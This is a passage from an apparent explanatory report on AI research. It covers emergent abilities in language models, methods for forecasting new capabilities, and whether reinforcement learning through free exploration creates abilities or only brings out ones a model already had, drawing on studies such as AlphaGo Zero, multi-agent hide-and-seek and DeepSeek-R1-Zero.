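Larger models can also be more consistent without being more predictable. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn sentences such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, based on grammatical structure, and a shortcut based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, three-layer models typically scored around 70 per cent. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the shortcut and applied it every time.

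### How an ability can arrive all at once

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) examines what changes inside a model at the moment of a jump, and offers an explanation for why jumps are sudden and why luck plays a part. The study used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each.

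In one test, the model sees a sequence, then sees most of it again, and must supply the last item. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, but at different points in training depending on the seed. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

The explanation involves attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. A model has many attention heads. At each position in the text, a head gives weights to the tokens so far and collects information mainly from those with the highest weights. Suppose the text is "7 3 9 4 7 3 9", so that the next number should be 4. The model can solve this with two heads:

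1. One head always attends to the token just before the current one. At the position of the 4, it records that a 9 came before.
2. Another head works at the final 9. It looks for an earlier position that came after a 9, finds the 4 and copies it.

Before the model learns these patterns, both heads spread their attention almost evenly, so the information about the 4 gets lost among everything else. The probability of the right answer rises sharply only when both patterns are in place.

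Baherwani and colleagues tested whether the attention patterns cause the jump. They took the first saved copy of a model that could do the task and the copy saved just before it, which could not. They made the older copy distribute its attention as the newer one did in up to 16 important heads, and changed nothing else. This recovered most of the missing ability, so the older copy had already learned most of what it needed except how to distribute its attention. The method also worked on other simple tasks, such as continuing a numbered list and identifying which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

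To find out why such patterns are hard to learn, Baherwani and colleagues built an artificial puzzle. The model receives 16 random binary digits and has to produce 16 more. Each new digit depends on three of the original ones. It is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1, and 0 otherwise. A model that uses only two of the right three digits can do no better than guessing, because the third decides the answer. Training therefore has little to build on until the model finds all three.

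When each answer depended on 8 of the 16 digits, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 digits out of 16, compared with 560 ways to choose 3. When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the model's attention towards the right digits, it learned the puzzle in fewer than 1,000 steps. Giving models more attention heads also helped. The researchers suspect that each head searches for a useful pattern separately, so a larger model has more chances to find one. If so, lucky discovery happens in reinforcement learning and also in ordinary pre-training, where the model never tries out its own answers.

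This account can also explain why overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud and colleagues had proposed that models learn many small skills abruptly, at different times, and that these jumps add up to a smooth curve. Baherwani and colleagues' findings support that idea.

These results also address part of Schaeffer and colleagues' objection. Baherwani and colleagues measured the probability of a single correct token, so neither long answers nor all-or-nothing marking can explain the jumps. But they tracked one prompt at a time during training, and different prompts for the same task jumped at different points, so an average over a whole benchmark would rise more gradually. The models were small and the tasks elementary, and nobody yet knows whether models acquire more advanced skills, such as writing software, in the same way.

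### Where the dispute stands

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model's abilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before claiming emergence, including using a continuous score, varying the prompts and looking for internal changes that precede the visible jump. It also recommends removing worked examples from the prompt. Lu and colleagues had concluded that many supposedly emergent abilities combine learning from such examples, memory and knowledge of language.

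Defenders of emergence have shown that some abrupt changes still appear under continuous scoring, and for a few simple abilities they have identified the change inside the model that produces them. Neither side has shown what share of a leading model's new abilities appear this way. Measuring that would take many full training runs at the same size, which are too expensive for the largest models. A developer who finds that a small model lacks a dangerous ability has learned only about that training run, because another model of the same size, trained on the same data with a different random seed, might have it.

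## How well can a new capability be forecast?

Under the EU's code of practice, companies with the most capable models should estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk category, which means forecasting abilities that no model has yet. The simplest method is to extend a line on a chart of general progress. The most specific is to watch for a particular change inside one model as it trains. More specific forecasts generally cover a shorter period and require more prior knowledge.

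### Trends in general ability

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the models that set a record when they came out and found, using data from 1 September 2026, that the record had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

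It also estimated how far the next record score might fall from the trend line, by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the scores and allowing for the usual scatter of models around it. The central forecast for 12 November 2026 was 168, with a 90 per cent chance of a score between about 164.5 and 174. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and two days later Epoch AI reported that the model had set a record of 174. That score was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the forecast range. One result at the edge of a 90 per cent range is weak evidence that progress has sped up again.

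The trend has changed before. Between March 2023 and February 2025, models that did not reason at length before answering gained only 6 points a year. Extending that older line to November 2026 gives about 146, more than 27 points below Claude Fable 5.2's score. Progress sped up after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. A line fitted to earlier scores could not reflect this new training method. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI treats every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, and other things also improved over that period.

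A single index also can't show which abilities will arrive. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into four kinds of ability. By its estimates, AI models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If the trend stays linear, models will pass the top human groups on fluid intelligence in 2027 and 2028. But four of the ten runs of the statistical model placed the human groups slightly differently, which moved these dates by a few months to years.

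People can also forecast by judgement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the results for 2025 with the median forecast in a survey. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40 per cent and the best result was 40.7. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the best result was 72.6. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Regulators most want to know about this sort of ability in advance. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a spike in newly disclosed software flaws after the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and signs that AI was finding such flaws at scale.

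### From loss to a score on one task

To forecast a particular ability, developers often train several small models and plot their scores on a task against their loss. They then fit a curve such as

score = a·exp(c·x) + b

where x measures a model's error on text it did not train on, and a, b and c are constants chosen to match the small models. Loss follows a scaling law of its own, so developers can estimate x for a larger model and read its expected score off the curve.

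Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often such curves fit. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores fell as the models' loss improved, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Only the last pattern is emergence as Wei and colleagues define it, so many of these forecasts would still fail even if every sudden jump were an artifact of the scoring.

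A trend that fits well in one study may also be absent from another. Two research groups tested their models on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. One group's scores rose and fell as loss improved, while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups' methods differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend, but only because its models were too similar in loss. The other group found a trend across a wider range of losses.

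Even the choice of text for measuring x can reverse a conclusion. When the researchers measured x on C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve faster on the question-answering task CoQA than models trained on C4. When they measured x on computer code, the C4 models seemed better. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, and they say better methods may yet make these forecasts more reliable.

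Poor training of the small models may be part of the problem. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, examined the scaling law for loss itself, which has the form

loss = ε + A/pᵅ + B/dᵝ

where p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data, and ε is the loss that would remain however large both became. They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. For each size, they tried many combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. With 4 combinations per size they could see no law at all. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

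Small models need this effort because they are much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. The search is feasible because a single run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Even with careful tuning, small errors grow as the forecast moves further from the data. Curves fitted to different samples of training runs agreed at the sizes tested but diverged at larger sizes. At very large sizes, the terms with p and d shrink towards zero, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the estimate of ε, and results from small models provide little information about ε.

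Forecasting specific abilities matters less to a company that only wants to choose between two designs. Models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have equal abilities, so the company can pick the design that reaches a given loss more cheaply without knowing what those abilities will be. A regulator does need to know, so it needs a good forecast of the abilities that come with a given loss as well as a good forecast of the loss.

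### Making an ability show itself early

Fitting a curve is no help when every existing model scores at chance, because there is no improvement to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to make some abilities appear sooner. A model that fails at a task when it sees a few examples in its prompt may rise above chance after fine-tuning on hundreds or thousands of examples. The more examples it trains on, the weaker the model can be and still succeed. Snell and colleagues measured how this threshold moves with the amount of fine-tuning data, then extended the pattern down to the handful of examples in a prompt. Their formula is

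E(D) = k·(log D)ᵅ + C

where D is the number of examples, E(D) is the pre-training loss at which scores begin to rise, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results.

Suppose models fine-tuned on 6,400 examples start to improve once their loss falls to 2.06. With 1,600 examples the threshold is 2.00, and with 400 it is 1.94, so each fourfold cut in data lowers it by 0.06. If α is 1, continuing the pattern to 5 examples gives a threshold of about 1.75, which is the forecast loss at which models will be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

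Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks: MMLU, mathematics word problems, CommonsenseQA, and a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted the formula to copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, then compared the forecasts with the performance of 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss threshold.

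That margin in loss can mean a large difference in model size. In a separate experiment, Snell and colleagues forecast when Meta's LLaMA 2 models would start to solve problems in the programming benchmark APPS. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 per cent of them. The forecast put the threshold at a loss only 0.15 lower than that model's, but reaching it would take a model with about 325 billion parameters (250 to 500 billion allowing for uncertainty). Nobody could check this forecast, because no LLaMA 2 model of that size was available.

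The method's forecasts also don't reach very far ahead. For MMLU and the mathematics problems, it forecast correctly from models trained with about a quarter of the computation the ability required, and for the other two benchmarks it needed about half. Forecasts can reach much further when smaller models can already do part of a task. Snell and colleagues cite one by OpenAI that covered a thousandfold increase in computation.

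Dangerous abilities pose a more basic difficulty, because someone must first collect examples for the model to train on. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may work less well for AI agents, which must combine many skills. The models they tested differed only in size and in how much text they had trained on, so it is unclear whether the method can forecast abilities that a model gains later, through reinforcement learning.

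### Warning signs within a training run

Forecasts based on size and loss treat all runs of the same design alike, although the random seed can affect whether and when an ability appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to forecast each run separately by looking inside the model as it trained.

The ability was copying, which means continuing a sequence as before when it starts to repeat. Models do this with the pair of attention heads described earlier. The first records the preceding token so that the second can find what to copy. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes earlier research on 34 models in which the first kind of head developed before the second. Every model with more than one layer then abruptly learned to copy.

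Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. An alarm went off when a first-layer head paid enough attention to the preceding token. The models learned to copy after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps, and those that set off the alarm earlier almost always learned earlier. The rank correlation was 0.977, where 1 would mean the same order. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the model learned to copy, about 15 per cent of the run. An alarm based on falling loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it was in effect detecting the change as it happened.

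Howe turned this into a rule that the ability would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. Guessing the middle of the observed range for every model would have been off by up to 875 steps. The rule was right for all 15 runs that Howe had set aside for testing. Howe then publicly committed to the rule before training new models, and it was right for all 10 wider models and 9 of 10 models that learned a different language.

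A warning system must also avoid false alarms. Howe trained 10 models on text with no repetition, where copying was no use, and 5 models with a single layer, which could not learn to copy. None set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language to cause false alarms. In this language, the preceding token helped to predict the next one even when nothing repeated, so the first head was useful even without copying. The alarm went off in all 10 runs in which copying was blocked.

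A stricter rule, which required the internal sign and a slight improvement in copying to appear at the same check, solved this problem. It gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In 10 normal runs in the same language, it ranked the arrival times perfectly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Howe had written down the rule before the runs, which makes its success more convincing than that of a rule devised afterwards.

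The fixed window did not suit every learning rate, because halving the rate more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. Across 80 runs with various settings, the alarm came about 84 per cent of the way to the step where the ability appeared, so Howe replaced the window with a rule that multiplies the alarm's step by 1.19. An alarm at step 5,000, for example, means that copying should appear at around step 5,950. This rule was right for all 5 models in a new test at another learning rate.

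These models are tiny, and Howe ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card. Howe also knew which head to watch, because researchers already understood how copying works. For most of the abilities that worry regulators, nobody knows what the early sign would be. Even a plausible sign can easily mislead, as the trick language shows. Howe could discover this only by training models in which copying could not develop. A company usually trains its largest model once, so it has no such models for comparison.

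Howe also examined saved versions of larger published models from three families. The first head again developed before copying did. In OLMo 2, it was present after 1 billion tokens, when the model could not yet copy. The first saved version that could copy came at 21 billion tokens, and that gap is too long to test the timing of a forecast.

### Predicting a finished model's answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that more capable models were easier to predict for one kind of decision. They asked whether an observer who has seen some of a model's answers about a case can predict its other answers about the same case.

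The researchers tested models on 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, which player is secretly the werewolf in a party game, and how social science experiments turned out. Each model answered 16 questions per case, some requiring an estimate of how likely something was and others a decision. For example, a model might estimate a 25 per cent chance that a patient has kidney disease. If its instructions are to recommend a test whenever the chance exceeds 20 per cent, it should do so. It should also accept a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. A model that gives the 25 per cent estimate but refuses the bet is harder to predict.

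Smolin and Wilder used a statistical model to infer a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the answers. They call this number the model's belief, without claiming that language models believe things as people do. They then used it to predict the remaining answers. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula was

log(P/(1 − P)) = a + b·log(z/(1 − z))

where P is the probability that the model says yes, z is the inferred belief, and a and b are constants for that type of question. Because b is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

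For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Less capable models did much worse. Weaker models also often gave different answers when the same choice was framed as a bet rather than as a rule about probabilities. This inconsistency largely disappeared in the strongest models. With the best models, asking only for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of using all the other answers.

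This is evidence against the idea that greater capability always makes a system less predictable. It also suggests that asking a model for a probability first is a practical way to predict its decision, though a predictable decision can still be wrong. The study compared models by overall capability, so it can't show what reinforcement learning or freedom to explore contributed. It also covered only single decisions about yes-or-no facts, which are much simpler than the long tasks that AI agents carry out.

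Predictions also depended on the model's reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between these attempts. An observer could generally predict a model's other answers better, sometimes much better, after seeing answers based on the same reasoning than after seeing answers based on a different attempt.

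## What has free exploration produced that imitation did not?

The case for letting systems find their own methods is older than large language models. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then stalls, and the breakthrough comes from a rival approach that uses far more computation and much less human knowledge.

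The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same pattern followed in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes these results to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who assume that computing power will stay fixed have little besides human knowledge with which to improve their programs, but search and learning can use more computation as it becomes available.

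In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argues against building human knowledge into AI systems by hand. He counts speech recognition that learns from huge training sets as a success, and by that standard a language model is also a success, since nobody wrote the rules of grammar into it. The essay therefore gives little reason to prefer exploration to imitation.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect developers to run out of human data good enough to improve a strong system, and they point out that new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from that data. They also think human judges hold systems back. If an expert scores a cake recipe just by reading it, a system can't learn to prefer a recipe that the expert underrates, but it can if people bake the cake and report how it tastes. Silver and Sutton call the tasters' score a grounded reward because it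 measures what happened rather than what someone expected to happen.

In a thought experiment by Silver and Sutton, a system that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved from one theory to the next by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that an AI system must do the same.

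Silver and Sutton argue against relying on imitation alone. They accept that earlier systems, which mastered games by trial and error, never progressed from simulators with one clear reward to messier real-world problems, and that training on human text gave AI a breadth those systems lacked. One of their main examples, AlphaProof, used both methods. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after starting with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generating 100 million more through trial and error with a proof checker.

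Silver and Sutton also concede much of what worries regulators, including that learning from experience will increase certain safety risks. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they suggest that such an agent could notice when people are unhappy with it and change its behaviour, that users' feedback could correct a badly chosen reward, and that real-world experiments take time, which may slow any self-improvement. They offer no experiments to support these benefits, and feedback can correct a bad reward only if people notice the problem in time.

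### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero provides the cleanest comparison between exploration and imitation. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described how this program from the company DeepMind learned the game from its rules alone. Its neural network looks at the board, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Before every move in training, the program tried out 1,600 continuations. At each point it followed the move with the highest value of

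Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average result in the search so far, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.6 and another 0.1. Initially, the first move's bonus U is six times the second's. After 11 visits to the first move and none to the second, the bonuses are 0.6/12 = 0.05 and 0.1/1 = 0.1. The second move now has the larger bonus, which pushes the program to explore it.

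The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose by itself, so the training procedure teaches the network to match the search. It does this by reducing

loss = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game (+1 or −1) and v is the network's forecast of it. For each move a, πₐ is the probability that comes out of the search and pₐ is the probability from the network. The last term discourages very large parameters. A better network then guides a better search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

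AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture to predict human experts' moves in games from the KGS Go server. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, so someone who knew how professionals play would have found its play easier to predict. It also played better at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

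This comparison controlled for network design, but it doesn't separate the advantage of exploring from the advantage of having an endless supply of new games. Silver and Sutton would say that supply is part of the benefit of exploring.

AlphaGo Zero's most famous result is weaker evidence. It beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0, but AlphaGo Lee had an older network design as well as having learned from human games. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to that design were each worth around 600 Elo points, and a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of the time. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, later beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. That match is closer to a fair test, because Master used the same algorithm and architecture but also learned from human games and had some hand-designed inputs.

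Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the program's strength to its freedom from the limits of human knowledge. Its games partly support this. The program rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned ladders, a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early, much later in training than the researchers expected. Anyone judging its progress by the order in which humans learn would therefore have underestimated it.

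Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch. The rules are exact, a computer can simulate them perfectly, and every finished game has a winner even if both sides move at random, so the program could start learning from its first game. A language model that writes random words will almost never produce a correct proof, so rewarding correct proofs would teach it almost nothing.

### Strategies nobody planned in hide-and-seek

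Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, set two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned +1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each game the seekers could not move and nobody scored. Agents lost points for straying too far from the play area, but no reward mentioned boxes or ramps. The teams went through six stages:

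1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together to make shelters and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million games, seekers used ramps to climb in.
4. Some 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
5. By 380 million games in total, seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter, which a quirk of the simulation allowed.
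6. Hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve. Fewer stages appeared when the starting layouts varied less, and the agents never reached the fourth stage when the researchers cut the amount of experience in each training update to a quarter or less of the standard amount.

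To test whether exploration for its own sake would work as well as competition, Baker and colleagues rewarded other agents for reaching situations they had rarely visited. These agents moved boxes often when the reward counted only the boxes' positions. They moved them much less when it also counted details such as rotation and speed, because they then had many more ways to reach a "new" situation without doing anything interesting. Undirected exploration worked best when a person first chose what was worth exploring, while competition gave agents a direction without that help.

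What the agents learned in hide-and-seek did not transfer well to new tasks. On three of five, they did slightly better than agents that started from scratch or had trained to seek novelty. When tested on building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch, even though they had built shelters in millions of games.

None of the agents learned from human demonstrations, so the experiment did not compare exploration with imitation. A few recordings of people using ramps might have taught the seekers to use them much sooner. The experiment does show that a simple reward can lead to a series of strategies that its designers neither described nor foresaw.

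### A language model without worked solutions

DeepSeek-AI applied a similar approach to language models in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's researchers suspect that human reasoning patterns "may limit model exploration" because worked solutions often leave out the steps where the writer checks the work or reconsiders. A model that imitates such solutions gets little practice in noticing its own mistakes.

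The training run started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and used questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The reward gave equal weight to getting the correct answer and to putting the reasoning and answer in the right format. It did not score how the model reasoned. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of more than 5 million attempts.

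On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent, well above the average human competitor's score.

The model's reasoning also changed. DeepSeek-AI's researchers counted words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end of the run. In one example, an intermediate version stops partway through an equation, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and starts the problem again. The answers also grew much longer, which would increase a raw count of these words even if reflection took up the same share of each answer.

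Part of the improvement came from allowing longer answers. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. They attribute the jump to this change, although elsewhere they describe the growth in the model's thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation". The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000, at about the same time as the new limit. No second run kept the old limit, so nobody knows how much of the later progress would have happened without the change.

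DeepSeek-AI also did not directly test its main hypothesis. That would take two runs that differ only in whether they start with human examples. Two other models from the same base allow a rough comparison. DeepSeek-V3 went through conventional post-training. R1 Dev2, an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1, first imitated a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning and then had reinforcement learning.

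| Test (per cent) | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 Dev2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 74.0 |
| Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad 2024 | 43.2 | 88.1 | 73.9 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| Code editing (Aider-Polyglot) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 25.6 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 72.0 |

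R1-Zero's lead over Dev2 in mathematics and science fits the hypothesis, but Dev2's lead in programming does not. Neither result is decisive, because the two runs differed in other ways. Dev2 kept the shorter limit on answers and had an extra reward for staying in one language, added because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. Dev2's examples were also only partly human, since the company made them by having people, and then another model, rewrite R1-Zero's successful answers in a more natural style.

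R1-Zero was much better at mathematics than the conventionally trained DeepSeek-V3. It was much worse at following instructions and editing code, skills that its rewards covered barely or not at all.

### What plain text prediction produced

GPT-3 learned only by predicting text, yet it could add three-digit numbers and pick up new tasks from its prompt. Other models trained the same way did far better than guessing on the MMLU exam. These are the standard examples of emergent abilities, and they are the strongest evidence against the claim that emergence needs free exploration, because the models developed them without searching for their own methods.

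Pre-training doesn't let a model explore in the sense used here, because the model never tries an approach and finds out what happens. Its guesses never enter the passage it is learning from, so even if it gives a high probability to the wrong word, the next word it sees is the one the human author wrote.

All training involves a search among possible parameter values, even the strictest imitation of human examples. Baherwani and colleagues, for example, suspect that each attention head searches separately for a useful pattern, which would be a search of this kind. A defender of exploration could count this as exploration, but then every learned system explores, and the advice to leave systems free to explore gives designers no guidance.

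A better reply is that people had already done the exploring. The text that models learn from includes rival proofs of the same theorem, programmers' failed attempts to fix a bug, and long arguments in which someone changes their mind. A model can learn several methods from this text without trying any of them. That explains how text prediction can produce such varied abilities, but variety in the training text is different from exploration by the learner. The text contains what people happened to try and write down, and it doesn't change as the model improves. A learner that explores makes new attempts, finds out which ones work, and changes what it tries as it improves.

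R1-Zero needed both imitation and free exploration. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, its base model had been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, which allowed it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Before reinforcement learning, it got 15.6 per cent of the AIME answers right. If it had had the same chance of answering each training question correctly, at least one of 16 attempts would have succeeded on about 93 per cent of them. A model that was almost never right would rarely have had a success to learn from. In early trials with two smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve AIME results, and the models' answers grew longer but became repetitive.

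DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that the web pages used to train its base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero might have picked up some of its reasoning habits from them. To test whether such material was necessary, the company ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for the standard version trained to follow instructions. On the 2025 exam, which took place after the base model's release, the scores were 18.1 and 4.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model that was not trained on another reasoning model's output, although this one had been trained on a great deal of mathematical text.

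A smaller model can also learn by imitation what a stronger model found through exploration. DeepSeek-AI trained a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters in two ways. The model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6 per cent when it instead imitated 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1. The imitation-trained version also did better on every other test. But this method requires a stronger model to imitate, and DeepSeek-AI's researchers think that going beyond human intelligence may still take larger models and more reinforcement learning. There is a separate dispute over how much of R1-Zero's own improvement came from new abilities and how much from skills its base model already had but rarely used.

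## Does exploration create abilities or bring out what a model already had?

R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose fivefold during training. The model may have found new methods, in which case exploration created the ability. Or it may have learned to use its existing methods more often, in which case pre-training created the ability and exploration only selected it. The difference matters to evaluators because if a base model already has a skill, they could in principle detect it before reinforcement learning begins.

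### What a group of attempts can teach

R1-Zero's training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), weights each attempt by comparing its reward with the others in its group. In symbols, this weight, called the advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and std is the standard deviation. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and only one attempt in 16 succeeds, the success gets a weight of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. Training therefore pushes hard towards a rare success when one turns up.

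If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model therefore learns least from the questions it most needs to learn from.

A model that answers a question correctly 0.1 per cent of the time will have at least one success in a group of 16 attempts with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. On average, it can learn from only one group in 63. If its success rate were one in a million, even a run as long as R1-Zero's, with more than 5 million attempts, would produce only about five successes.

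This arithmetic suggests that training can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. But a model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on easier questions may raise its success rate on a harder one until it starts to succeed. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens.

### Base models with many attempts

To find out what a model can do at all, researchers let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. To reduce the effect of luck, they usually make n attempts, where n is at least k, count the number of correct ones, c, and calculate for each problem

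pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78 per cent.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@100. For example, a base model that solves each of two test problems in 5 per cent of attempts has a pass@1 of 5 per cent and a pass@100 of over 99 per cent. If the trained model solves one problem in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the other, its pass@1 rises to 45 per cent but its pass@100 falls to 50 per cent.

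Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

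They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems (%) | Pass@256, training problems (%) | Pass@1, new problems (%) | Pass@256, new problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

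On new problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. After that, the model gained 3 points in pass@1 and lost more than 4 in pass@256.

A base model might solve some problems after many attempts only by lucky guessing, since AIME answers are whole numbers and the verifier checks only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On a school mathematics benchmark, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23. The results followed the same pattern in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

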